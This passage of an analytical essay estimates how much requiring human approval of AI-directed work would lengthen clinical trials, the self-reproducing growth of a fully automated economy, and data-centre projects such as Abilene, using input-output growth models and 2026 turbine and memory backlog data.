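A trial like those Getz described takes nearly three years from final plan to finished database. A twelve-week review would take up 7 percent of the combined time. If AI removed all the preparation and the work at the end, 852 days would remain, and the review's share would rise to 9 percent. If recruitment also became instant, about 350 days would remain, and the share would rise to 19 percent. Even then, a one-day approval would take up only 0.3 percent. A quick human decision would therefore delay a trial very little, but the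 kind of expert review people might want before trusting an AI system's plan would delay it much more.

### Fewer experiments

Better predictions could make many experiments unnecessary. Amodei hopes that improved cell and animal models, or even simulations, will predict more accurately what a drug does in people, so that trials need fewer attempts. This seems to undermine the argument's first premise, that physical limits remain under full automation, but it also reduces the number of approvals. A project that needs $n$ experiments in sequence takes $n(c+d)$, so halving $n$ halves the time people spend deciding and leaves their share of the total unchanged.

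Better prediction of which drugs will succeed could avoid many failed trials. According to figures Getz presented for 2014 to 2021, 63 percent of drugs passed from Phase I to Phase II, 31 percent from Phase II to Phase III, and 58 percent from Phase III to an application for approval. At those rates, companies must take about nine drugs into Phase I, between five and six into Phase II and just under two into Phase III for every drug that reaches an application. If they could predict success perfectly, they would take only one into each phase. Reviewers would have about a fifth as many decisions to make, but the successful drug would reach patients no sooner, because its own trials would take just as long.

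The evidence so far fits this pattern. The IQVIA Institute found higher success rates among AI-driven programmes in 2025, while the whole clinical process lengthened to 10 years, according to Applied Clinical Trials. The success rates are early figures, and companies may have used AI on easier problems first. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reported that no AI-discovered drug had won American approval as of July 2026, and some sceptics expected about 90 percent of new drugs to keep failing.

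Running experiments in parallel reduces delays from approval but requires more approval capacity. A laboratory that would have tried ten mixtures one after another can try a hundred at once and learn as much from one round. This removes nine waits for approval, but the reviewer must read a hundred proposals instead of ten. Running experiments in parallel also can't help when the design of the second experiment depends on the result of the first.

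A substitute for an experiment may be much faster than the experiment itself. If a one-hour simulation replaces a 60-day study, $n$ stays the same but $c$ falls sharply, and a one-day approval goes from 1.6 percent of the cycle to 96 percent. Computational experiments in AI research can already be this short.

### Faster experiments and durations that stay long

Amodei thinks trials themselves could become much shorter. In his view, they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. Regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he argues they should have done it in about two. He thinks a drug that works really well could plausibly take about a year from start to finish.

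A fixed delay for human approval takes up a larger share of a drug programme when the rest of the work is faster. *Trained Immunity* lists five main milestones in developing a drug: choosing the candidate, getting permission to test it in people, showing an effect in patients, committing to Phase III and applying for permission to sell. If waiting for a person's decision stopped all work for an additional month at each milestone, the delays would make up 4 percent of the total time for a programme that would otherwise last 10.5 years, and 29 percent for one that would otherwise last a year.

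Teslo argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that the one-year estimate confuses the chance that a trial succeeds with the speed at which it produces data. Osteoporosis already has an excellent animal model, and Phase III trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7 percent of the time, against an average of about 57.8 percent for all diseases. But they still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because researchers have to wait for enough participants to break a bone, however likely the drug is to work.

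The length of an osteoporosis trial isn't entirely fixed. Twice as many participants would have the same number of fractures in roughly half the time, so the length depends partly on the budget. A trial of a drug with a very large effect would also need fewer fractures to show that the drug works. But a one-year trial can't detect a side effect that appears only in the third year, however many people take part.

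Researchers can sometimes shorten a trial by measuring a substitute that shows results sooner. In osteoporosis, they could measure a rise in bone density instead of a fall in fractures. Teslo says that the science was available, but that qualifying bone density for this use took 12 years because of scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process. The length of a trial therefore depends partly on what people agree to accept as proof. A commenter in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of Amodei's bottlenecks are unavoidable.

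Still, the commenter's doubt doesn't make a three-year side effect appear sooner, and treatments for ageing may need even longer follow-up unless researchers find a reliable early sign that they work. Where patients need three years of observation, a one-day approval adds about 0.1 percent to the trial and a twelve-week review adds about 8 percent. The same drug may have come from laboratory rounds that could one day take less than a day each. A one-day approval would more than double the length of such a round. Requiring a person to approve each human trial, while letting software check the individual plates, would therefore add far less time than requiring a person to approve both.

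## How fast automated industry could expand, and what an approval delay costs it

Factories can help build more factories, so in an economy that reinvests most of its output, physical growth is limited by how quickly machines and buildings can produce more of themselves. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has estimated the maximum rate for a fully automated economy. Anyone who argues that physical limits will hold growth down needs an estimate like his. His model can also be used to calculate how much growth an economy would lose if new factories had to wait for a person's decision.

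### What the tables record

Every five years the US government surveys businesses about what they buy and from whom. It combines the answers into input-output tables, which show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder uses the tables for 2017, the latest available. He assumes that robots and AI do all the work but use the same production methods as in 2017.

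Suppose first that a single industry makes everything. To produce a dollar of output a year, it uses up 50 cents' worth of materials and wears out 10 cents' worth of machinery, which leaves 40 cents to reinvest. If it needs 50 cents' worth of machinery and buildings for each dollar of yearly output, it can expand at a rate of 40/50, or 0.8 a year. (These numbers are invented.)

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of his series, applies the same reasoning to 398 industries at once:

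$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx.$$

Here $x$ lists the output of every industry. The industries use up $Ax$ as materials and need $Dx$ to replace worn-out capital. The rest, $gBx$, is new capital, where $B$ gives how much capital each industry needs and $g$ is the growth rate. The calculation finds the highest $g$ at which some mix of industries can supply all its own needs. This $g$ is an eigenvalue, and the mix of industries is its eigenvector.

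In that mix, construction makes up nearly 20 percent of output, up from 4.7 percent in today's economy, and machinery makes up 17 percent, up from 1.1 percent. Most consumer services disappear because they don't help produce more machines.

The growth rates in this model compound continuously, so at a rate of 0.59 a year, output grows by about 80 percent in a year and doubles in $\ln 2/0.59 \approx 1.2$ years.

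### From free labour to a realistic rate

If labour cost nothing and plants kept today's working hours, the maximum rate would be 0.61 a year. It would rise to 0.85 if plants ran day and night with realistic stops for maintenance, as in a wartime mobilisation, and to 1.38 if no machine ever stopped. *The AI Industrial Explosion* predicts that a robot economy would fall between the last two cases, because robots could do maintenance faster than human crews, but equipment would still have to cool and cutting tools would wear out.

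Including the cost of robots and computers lowers the wartime rate from 0.85 to 0.79. The central estimate uses a price of \$30,000 for a mass-produced humanoid robot. If the robot works nearly all the time at a job worth \$30 an hour, it does about \$260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. A server with eight AI chips, together with its share of a data centre, costs about \$425,000. On a middling estimate of the human brain's computation, the server could replace more than a hundred workers and pay for itself in about a week.

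Tenfold increases in these costs slow growth substantially in Binder's tables, although he writes that they would not affect the growth rate significantly. With robots ten times as expensive and ten times as much computing per worker, the wartime rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the economy doubles in 18 months instead of 11. That is still extremely fast, but after ten years the economy with the lower costs would be about 27 times as large as the other.

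Rapid growth also uses up the best mineral deposits. If all mining and drilling needed twice as much capital, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.70 a year, mostly because of oil and gas. Over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc might need two or three times the capital, and iron about one and a half times, but together these increases would lower the rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a more serious problem because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. An economy without fossil fuels could grow at about 0.50 a year on nuclear power, or 0.45 on solar power with four hours of battery storage. The solar figure is probably optimistic because four hours of storage wouldn't last through a night.

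New capital also takes time to become useful. A half-built factory contains steel and machinery that produce nothing. Cost figures already include this wait, but only at ordinary interest rates, so a two-year project at 5 percent interest costs about 10 percent more. In an economy that doubles in ten months, the same project ties up resources that could have more than doubled by then. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes average waits of six months for structures and one month for equipment, which lower the rate from 0.70 to 0.59.

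Finally, people consume some of the output, and how much they consume is a choice that can't be determined from the tables. A standard economic model that weighs consumption now against more output later gives a growth rate of 0.32.

| Included in the estimate | Today's working hours | Wartime hours | No stops at all | Doubling time at wartime hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 10 months |
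| Plus robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 11 months |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 12 months |
| Plus time to build | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 14 months |
| Plus consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 26 months |

This calculation is consistent with the argument's first premise, since growth still has a physical limit under full automation. But the limit is very high. Even with consumption included, the wartime rate of 0.32 means growth of 38 percent a year, above the threshold for explosive growth.

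### Getting there from today's economy

The American economy could not start growing at these rates as soon as AI and robots could do every job, because it makes plenty of meals and haircuts but too few machine tools. Binder modelled the transition with a simplified table of 71 industries, choosing which ones to expand at each moment without letting people's consumption fall below today's level.

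In this model, machinery and metal production double within months because they start so small. Electricity is the slowest important industry to grow, because it is already large and new power plants need a lot of capital. Electricity output is also a reasonable measure of the economy's size, since everything needs energy. With realistic construction times and savings, it takes about four to five years to double. The next doubling takes a little over two years, and by then the economy is close to the mix of industries that grows fastest.

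Taking apart existing buildings and equipment for reuse would save only a few months, because people still need most of what exists and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for making steel. Raising the saving rate above about 70 percent of income wouldn't speed up the first doubling, because the industries that make capital goods would already be expanding as fast as they can.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* supports its estimate by citing Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025), who arrived at a similar speed with much simpler arithmetic. American manufacturing produces about half as much value each year as its physical capital is worth, so it might take two years to reproduce itself. They thought AI management could cut this to a year or less. They also considered a humanoid robot that costs \$100,000 and does \$240,000 of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months,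 but factories to build the robots are expensive and slow to construct, so they lengthened the estimate to one or two years before allowing for cheaper AI labour. They concluded that the number of robots could double in about a year.

The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because they aren't fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method. Both estimates also assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

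### The cost of waiting for approval

A delay in approving new capital can lower a physical limit of this kind, because the maximum growth rate depends partly on how long new capital takes to enter use. Approval would not slow growth if growth had to wait anyway for something that approval couldn't delay.

A model with one industry shows by how much. Suppose that each unit of capital $K$ produces $a$ units of new capital a year, and that new capital enters use $L$ years after it is produced. Then capital grows according to

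$$\frac{dK(t)}{dt} = aK(t-L).$$

If capital grows steadily at rate $g$, the amount in use $L$ years ago was smaller by a factor of $e^{-gL}$. The growth rate therefore satisfies

$$g = a e^{-gL}.$$

This equation comes from the industrial explosion series. The cost of delay below is an original calculation based on it. Taking logarithms gives $\ln g = \ln a - gL$, and differentiating with respect to $L$ gives

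$$\frac{dg}{dL} = -\frac{g^2}{1+gL}.$$

The wartime rate before any waiting, $a$, is 0.788. With an average wait of six months, $g$ is 0.587. (The table's 0.59 is nearly the same by coincidence, since it includes costlier mining but a shorter wait for equipment.) By the formula, $g$ then falls by about 0.27 per year of extra delay, or 0.005 per week.

| Extra wait for all new capital | Growth rate | Output after ten years | Time behind after ten years |
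|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.587 | | |
| One day | 0.587 | 0.7% lower | 5 days |
| One week | 0.582 | 5% lower | 1 month |
| One month | 0.566 | 19% lower | 4.5 months |
| Three months | 0.530 | 44% lower | 13 months |
| One year | 0.420 | 81% lower | 4 years |

The last two columns show the same loss in different ways, and which seems more important depends on what people care about. With a one-week approval delay, an economy would be 338 times its original size after ten years instead of 356 times, and would reach 356 times about a month later. Someone who mainly wants the world to become rich might consider that a very small loss. A country that fears a faster rival might find 44 percent less industrial output unacceptable, even if it could catch up with the rival's present output in 13 months.

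The single-industry equation agrees well with the full model. With a three-month wait for all capital, the equation gives a rate of 0.67 and the full model gives 0.66. With a six-month wait, the full model gives 0.58. If equipment takes about five weeks to enter use and only the wait for structures rises from three months to six, the full model's rate falls from 0.70 to 0.66, which leaves output about a third lower after ten years.

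These losses occur even when approvers have time to spare. The third premise, that loosening approval adds little output, can therefore be false when loosening means making each decision faster, even if it is true when loosening means letting people make more decisions.

### When in a project people decide

The delay in the formula is the time that capital spends unused, rather than the time a project takes. Materials arrive throughout construction, so in a six-month build the average beam or machine waits about three months before the factory opens. A one-week stop on the last day holds up everything in the building and adds a full week to the average wait, while a one-week stop halfway through holds up only half the materials and adds half a week.

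A week of review before construction begins may cause no delay. If AI systems prepare designs early, people can review the designs for next year's factories while robots build this year's, and the steel goes to sites that already have approval, so no capital sits idle. This works less well when the designs depend on very recent results, since a plan that waits months may be out of date by the time anyone can use it.

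The plant in the earlier example needs four sign-offs of two weeks each. If work stops for a sign-off when the plant is a quarter, half and three quarters built, and again when it is finished, the eight weeks of stoppage add five weeks to the average wait. If all new capital faced a delay of that length, the economy's output would be about 21 percent lower after ten years. If all four sign-offs took place before anyone ordered materials, the loss could be close to zero.

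The review may also improve what gets built. From $g = ae^{-gL}$, an extra delay $\Delta L$ leaves growth unchanged if the review raises $a$ by a factor of $e^{g\Delta L}$. To offset its delay at a growth rate of 0.587, a one-week review would have to make new capital 1.1 percent more productive, for instance by finding design faults, and a three-month review would have to make it 16 percent more productive. Quick checks could easily achieve the 1.1 percent gain in an industry where new plants often fail to work as planned, but a 16 percent gain looks difficult unless AI designs are quite bad.

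### Why the first doubling suffers most

The ten-year figures assume that the economy has already reached its fastest-growing mix of industries. In Binder's transition model, delay slows growth even more in the years before that. If the economy reinvests everything above today's consumption and new capital enters use at once, electricity output doubles in 2.4 years. With a one-year lag on all new capital, doubling takes 5.6 years, so each month of lag postpones the first doubling by about three months on average.

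Approval delays add up because capital is built from earlier capital. A new power station needs turbines from a new turbine plant, and the turbine plant needs steel from a new mill. If the mill, the plant and the power station each wait an extra month for approval, the power station opens three months late. Building parts of the chain in parallel helps only where existing factories can supply them.

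Part of the delay occurs only once, because the model starts with no factories under construction, so with a one-year lag nothing new comes into use for the whole first year. The lag lengthens the second doubling by less, from 1.4 to 2.2 years. Lower savings also reduce the effect a little. If the economy can reinvest at most 30 percent of its income, the one-year lag postpones the first doubling from 3.8 to 6.7 years, or by 2.9 months for each month of lag instead of 3.2.

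The lag in this model includes ordinary construction time as well as any approval time. A government that wanted a cautious start might still accept a long delay for the first few hundred factories, when mistakes are most likely and people know least about how the systems behave. But it should expect that caution to delay expansion by years, even if each decision takes only months.

### Objections to the estimate

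All these losses would be smaller if the physical limit were lower than the input-output tables suggest. Some readers of the series expected advanced computer chips to be the limit, because chip factories are very complex and have long supply chains. Binder finds that robots and chips together make up only a small fraction of an automated economy's output, so the economy could put much more effort into them without slowing greatly. But an industry with a small share of output may still be unable to expand quickly, however much money it receives. Binder acknowledges that he hasn't studied chips in detail and that the simplified tables might hide the problem by grouping chips into a larger industry. His lag estimates also cover only the time it takes to make equipment, not the years buyers may spend on a waiting list, which matter a great deal in the present shortages.

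If chips did hold everything else back, human approval would slow growth less, because people could approve other factories while the builders waited for chips. Delays in approving chip factories would then matter most, since they would slow the whole economy.

Demand might also limit growth, since today's firms only produce what somebody eventually wants. Binder points out that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But if output doubled every 1.2 years, it would rise tenfold in about four years, after a slower transition lasting a few years. After that, his case relies more on competition. If two countries start out equal and could both grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests only half its output, the other will produce about twice as much after two years. Governments might therefore keep building factories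 even when consumers had everything they wanted.

They might also decide not to. Vasco Grilo, who shared Forethought's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That is a fair criticism of using the tables as a forecast. *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation never happens. But a conditional estimate is enough to compare an approval rule with full automation.

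Annual doubling can't hold under every kind of regulation, although the notes to Forethought's interview describe it as holding even under heavy regulation. If rules added a year to the wait for all new capital, the doubling time in the one-industry equation would rise from 14 months to 20. Rules that made factories more expensive without delaying them might slow growth much less.

The way the numbers were produced also calls for caution. Binder used Anthropic's AI model Claude throughout the project, and he says the technical appendices relied heavily on AI and are less polished than the main text. He revised the robot and computing figures in May 2026, which lowered the growth rates moderately. However, tables for other rich countries give similar rates, and coarser international data for the United States give 0.54, compared with 0.61 from his detailed tables. The estimate of roughly a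 year therefore doesn't depend on one unusual table, although every version assumes that robots can do the work.

### Faster growth makes delay more expensive

The assumption of fixed technology is harder to defend for long. Binder expects it to fail within a few doublings, when AI minds would greatly outnumber human ones, but he uses it to keep the estimate conservative. Even without new technology, the economy could grow faster if people chose known production methods suited to cheap labour.

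Factories without human workers need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. In an economy that doubles every year, it would also make sense to build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine that lasted 30 years would spend almost all of its life as a negligible part of the capital stock. With cheap robot labour, industries could also return to older methods that used more workers and fewer machines. A 1947 steel mill tied up less capital per ton than a modern one, and the maximum self-reproduction rate of American production methods has more than halved since then.

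Together, these changes give a central estimate for the growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. This assumes that AI cuts construction times to the fastest anyone has demonstrated and that regulatory waits disappear. Some of the inputs are shaky because Claude estimated, without measurements, how much cheaper and less durable each kind of equipment could be made.

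An approval delay causes a much larger loss at these speeds. When the wait for new capital is short compared with the doubling time, the loss from extra delay is roughly proportional to the square of the growth rate, $g^2$, so doubling the growth rate makes the loss from the same delay up to four times as large. The table shows the effect of an extra week, assuming an average wait of six months at the slowest rate and three months at the others.

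| Growth rate | Doubling time | Output after five years | Productivity gain that would repay the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.587 | 14 months | 2.5% lower | 1.1% |
| 1 | 8 months | 7% lower | 1.9% |
| 2 | 4 months | 22% lower | 3.9% |

Today's experience is a poor guide to how much an approval delay would slow automated industry. If an economy of the same kind grew at 3 percent a year, delaying all new capital by an extra week would lower its output by only about 0.02 percent after ten years. People used to such an economy may reasonably consider a week's wait negligible.

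Better technology could allow much faster growth than this. The last part of the series estimates that an energy system designed to reproduce itself quickly, using thin solar panels that last a single year, could double in about 16 days, even after allowing for the factories, storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and another industry might well limit the economy to slower growth. Physical limits would also remain, since the panels need daylight and copper takes about a week to refine. If every panel and machine also had to wait a week for a person's approval, the doubling time would rise from 16 days to about 20.

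## Data centres, chips and electricity in 2026

The current AI build-out is far from fully automated. People choose the sites, sign the contracts and check the engineering, yet the shortages holding builders back are mostly of power equipment and chips. This supports the argument from physical limits. But some of these shortages exist only because there are too few factories, and an automated economy could build more.

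### One data centre in Texas

OpenAI's data centre at Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings and cost about \$31 billion. The developer Crusoe built it, and Oracle owns the chips. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks each building in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, using satellite images, permits and company statements. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* tracks the site's power plant, and Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives the date when work on the first buildings began.

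| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing land and preparing the ground | May to September 2024 | 3 to 4 |
| Putting up and equipping the first buildings | September 2024 to September 2025 | 12 |
| Installing and starting the chips in Building 1 (part of the 12 months) | June to September 2025 | 3 |
| Building the first 360 MW of on-site gas power | December 2024 to January 2026 | 13 |
| From cleared land to Building 1 in operation | May 2024 to September 2025 | 16 |
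| From cleared land to all eight buildings in operation | May 2024 to November 2026 | 29 |

Several of these dates are estimates. Crusoe announced in September 2025 that the first phase, Buildings 1 and 2, was live, but Building 2 still looked unfinished in satellite images, and Epoch AI estimates that it became fully operational in December. The 29 months are counted from when the land was cleared, so they exclude the investment decision and early design work.

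The first two buildings didn't have to wait for new power because the site already had a 200-megawatt substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024. The on-site gas plant opened four months after Building 1, and a larger substation was still unfinished in January 2026. A developer starting without a grid connection would probably have taken longer.

Commissioning, in which engineers install the computers and test everything together, takes a few months at most sites. Epoch AI normally assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation. For another Texas site, in Shackelford County, it adds six months to the official completion date.

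Abilene is fast, but other sites may be faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power. The shortest time was a projection by Elon Musk's xAI for its Colossus 2 site. The same survey projected that Abilene would reach a gigawatt in July 2026. Total power is usually about 1.3 times what the computers draw, so Abilene probably reached a gigawatt only when its last two buildings opened, around November.

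People made the decisions throughout and still built a very large computing facility in 16 months. They may have caused some delay, because the 16 months include whatever time they spent deciding, and a fully automated builder might have needed much less time.

### Electricity demand

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published its latest outlook in November 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees \$4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), data centres used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. In the agency's main scenario, that use doubles to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, which implies about 500 now. Doubling in five years means growth of 15 percent a year, slightly below the 2025 rate. The IEA says shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment lower its projection.

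Large AI sites are growing much faster than data centres as a whole. The agency tracked 93 of them and found that their capacity had risen tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026. They would reach about 50 gigawatts once complete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A constraint can bind, in other words, while output still grows at an extraordinary rate. (These figures cover data centres only, whereas the modelled doubling of electricity output in four to five years covers the whole economy.)

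DIGITIMES's *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers* (2026) reports from two trade events in Taipei that the industry worried more about getting electricity on time than about whether enough existed. This is consistent with the estimate in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, since 30 gigawatts is only about 5 percent of the country's generating capacity. It would be half of France's capacity and 90 percent of Britain's, so in those countries the amount of electricity would matter as well as its timing.

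Getting power to a particular site can be slow even in a country with plenty of it. TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's \$32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids* (2026) says that a renewable power project takes one to five years and transmission lines take three to five times as long. Many developers are therefore building their own gas plants, as Crusoe did. Grid connections and the permits for them raise separate questions about human approval.

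### Turbines, transformers and memory

The queue for large gas turbines is now very long. GE Vernova (2026), a major manufacturer, said its orders and reservations grew from 100 to 116 gigawatts in the second quarter of the year. They had reached 122 gigawatts by the third quarter, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026), and the company expected at least 130 by the end of December. Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026) reported in July that the company was already taking reservations for delivery in 2031.

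In August, Siemens Energy quoted waits of three years or more for gas turbines (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). According to an American workshop report, some large turbines take over five years to arrive, while smaller ones take 18 to 36 months (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*).

Transformers, which convert grid electricity to the voltage a site needs, are among the power equipment in short supply. Siemens Energy plans to increase its capacity to make them by 50%, but its target date is 2030. GE Vernova has agreed to pay \$9 billion for Trench Group, which makes high-voltage grid equipment, according to Teleborsa's *GE Vernova rivede al rialzo guidance 2026 dopo solito terzo trimestre* (2026). The purchase transfers existing production to GE Vernova and doesn't by itself increase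 global supply.

AI chips also need large amounts of fast memory. Kwak Noh-jung, chief executive of the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, said in August that the memory shortage would last until the end of 2030 and that supply and demand would be more balanced afterwards, according to Asianet Newsable's *SK hynix open to more US investment, sees chip shortage until 2030*. The company repeated the forecast in its third-quarter results. It blamed the difficulty of the most advanced manufacturing processes and how long it takes to build new plants, as quoted in TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026).

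Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. These agreements are better evidence of high demand than the company's forecast, because a memory seller has an interest in predicting a shortage. They can't confirm the forecast for 2030, but buyers rarely commit years ahead to something they expect to find easily.

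Memory supply is still growing. SK hynix expects market-wide sales of DRAM, the main type of working memory, to grow by around 25 percent in 2027, given what manufacturers can supply, according to a Korean report on its earnings call (조, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지 지속 전망"*). At that pace, the amount sold would double in about three years.

Buyers are paying high prices and signing long contracts for both power and memory, which suggests that each limits part of the build-out. If every data centre needed them in fixed proportions, only the scarcer one would be a limit, and buyers would not accept such terms for the other. Some developers have power and are waiting for chips, while others have chips and are waiting for power. DIGITIMES may be right about the sites its analysts heard about, but "power, not chips" is too simple for the industry as a whole. Money seems to be a lesser problem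 for now, since Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth.

### Backlog and fabrication time

The average wait for a turbine rose from about two years in 2021 to almost five in 2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, whose figures The Vanguard USA also gives. Most of the increase is backlog rather than manufacturing time, because orders rose much faster than production and manufacturing is unlikely to have become three years slower.

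Let $Q$ be the backlog in gigawatts, including turbines already in production, $r$ the gigawatts that the factories deliver each year, and $f$ the time it takes to make one turbine. If the factories fill orders in sequence, a new order takes about

$$W = \max\left(\frac{Q}{r},\, f\right)$$

years. GE Vernova has a backlog of 122 gigawatts. If it delivered 25 gigawatts a year, which is roughly consistent with reservations that run into 2031, a new customer would wait almost five years. Doubling production would cut the wait to about two and a half years. Increasing it tenfold would reduce $Q/r$ to six months, but the customer would still have to wait for $f$.

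Based on the 2021 average, fabrication takes roughly two years at most, and may well take less. Crusoe ordered ten small turbines in December 2024 and finished its first gas plant at Abilene 13 months later. Crusoe didn't name the site the order was for, but Cleanview thinks it was probably Abilene. If the GE Vernova units in that plant came from the December order, making, delivering and installing them took 13 months at most.

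More plants would also end the memory shortage, but each chip would still take months to process. The plants take years to build now, though robots might build them faster. So in the comparison with full automation, only fabrication time counts as a lasting physical limit. The backlogs of 2026 would shrink as more plants were built, and so would any time for approval that depended on those backlogs.

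Wood Mackenzie expects turbine waits to start falling by 2027 as new factories open. Approvers could use those waits today to review projects without adding delay, but that spare time may start to disappear well before any economy is fully automated.

### The large decisions

Some decisions in a project like Abilene commit a great deal of money at once: choosing the site, arranging the finance, signing the customer, deciding whether to build a power plant and ordering the main equipment. Crusoe ordered turbines at least twice, 10 in December 2024 and 19 in June 2025.

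If a large AI site involves 20 decisions of this size and five experts spend two weeks on each, the work takes 200 person-weeks, or about four people for a year. Covering all 93 sites that the IEA tracks over three years would take about 130 full-time experts. These numbers are guesses, but the supply of approvers would become a problem only if they were far too low. Cleanview reports that thousands of people worked around the clock at Abilene alone.

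Approval can also easily take place during the wait for equipment, provided that the equipment is ordered first. If a turbine takes three years to arrive and the building takes 16 months, people can spend 20 months approving the building's design, cooling system and operating contracts and still have the building ready when the turbine arrives. A twelve-week expert review would take up only a small part of that time. Even if extra factories cut the wait for the turbine to two years, eight months would remain for approval.

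This fails if nobody may order the turbine until a person has approved the project. The order is then the first step on the critical path, and a four-week review postpones everything after it by at least four weeks. In a growing queue the loss is larger, because other buyers order in the meantime. If orders arrive at a rate $a$ and the factory delivers at a rate $r$, waiting for a time $d$ before ordering postpones delivery by

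$$\frac{a}{r}\,d.$$

Siemens Energy booked orders for 15 gigawatts in one quarter, an annual rate of 60 gigawatts. Its backlog of 70 gigawatts and wait of about three years suggest that it delivers roughly 23 gigawatts a year. At those rates, a four-week review before ordering would postpone delivery by about ten weeks, because the orders other buyers placed during the review would take that long to fill.

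However, the economy as a whole may lose nothing. If every buyer in the world spent four weeks on approval, they would all join the queue four weeks later in the same order. The queue would be shorter, but the factory would still deliver the same turbines on the same dates. The delay to one project is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a general rule, at least while factories have years of orders waiting. A country that adopted the rule alone would be worse off, because foreign buyers would move ahead of its own.

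An approval delay reduces the number of turbines built if it holds up the factories that make them. If GE Vernova were about to open plants that doubled its output from 25 to 50 gigawatts a year, opening them a month late would lose about 2 gigawatts of output. Once new factories had cleared the backlog, manufacturers would start each order as it came in, so even a general rule would delay deliveries by the full length of the review.

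Reservations could avoid part of the problem. GE Vernova lets customers reserve a place in production ahead of a firm order. A rule could allow an AI system to reserve a place while people considered the project, and the place would go to another customer if they rejected it. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether a reservation counts as a consequential action. If the rule treated every deposit as consequential, people would have to complete their review before the system could reserve a place, and the review would again add to the project's total time.

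### The small decisions

An approval rule could go much further and require a signature for every engineering choice, such as the route of a pipe or the make of a valve. Suppose a site like Abilene involves 100,000 such choices and a person needs 15 minutes to check each one. The checks would take 25,000 hours, or five or six people working for the 29 months. Checking all 93 of the IEA's sites, again over three years, would take about 400 people. Enough of the right specialists might be hard to find in some places, but the total is small for an industry that invested \$565 billion in 2025.

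Decisions can delay a project when they have to be made one after another. Building 1 took 483 days from cleared land to operation. The table shows how much longer it would have taken if some of its decisions had been on the critical path and work had stopped for each one.

| Choices that wait in turn | One hour for each answer | One day for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours (+0.1%) | 10 days (+2%) |
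| 100 | 4 days (+1%) | 100 days (+21%) |
| 1,000 | 42 days (+9%) | 1,000 days (+207%) |

With 1,000 such choices and a day for each answer, the building would take over four years. The reviewers would spend only 250 hours on the work, so almost all the added time would be waiting. Engineers on site already avoid much of this waiting by settling small matters themselves. A rule that sent every question to a distant office for approval would delay construction by much more than the hours reviewers spent answering.

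By Amdahl's law, the same waits would lengthen a faster build by a larger percentage. If robots cut the 483 days to 120, the same 100 one-day waits would add 83 percent to the build time instead of 21 percent.

Repeating a design reduces the number of choices people have to review. Abilene's eight buildings each have 103 megawatts of computing power, and if their designs are largely the same, people can approve the design once and then review only the changes. If a tenth of the choices differ from one building to the next, reviewers face the equivalent of 1.7 buildings instead of eight. The gain disappears if AI systems redesign each building to improve on the last, as people would presumably want them to.

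As with factories, waiting for approval costs more late in a project than early on. Computer hardware makes up about two thirds of the cost of a typical data centre, on Epoch AI's figures, or about \$2.7 billion of the \$3.9 billion for each building at Abilene. If the hardware is useful for five years, each week it sits installed but idle wastes about \$10 million.

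## Regulatory clearance as a form of human approval

Data centre builders wait for permits and grid connections as well as for turbines and memory chips. An official decides whether to grant a permit, so human approval is already holding up any project that is waiting for one. The argument from physical limits treats all these waits alike, as things that would slow an automated economy whether or not people approved what AI systems did.

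### The double-counting problem

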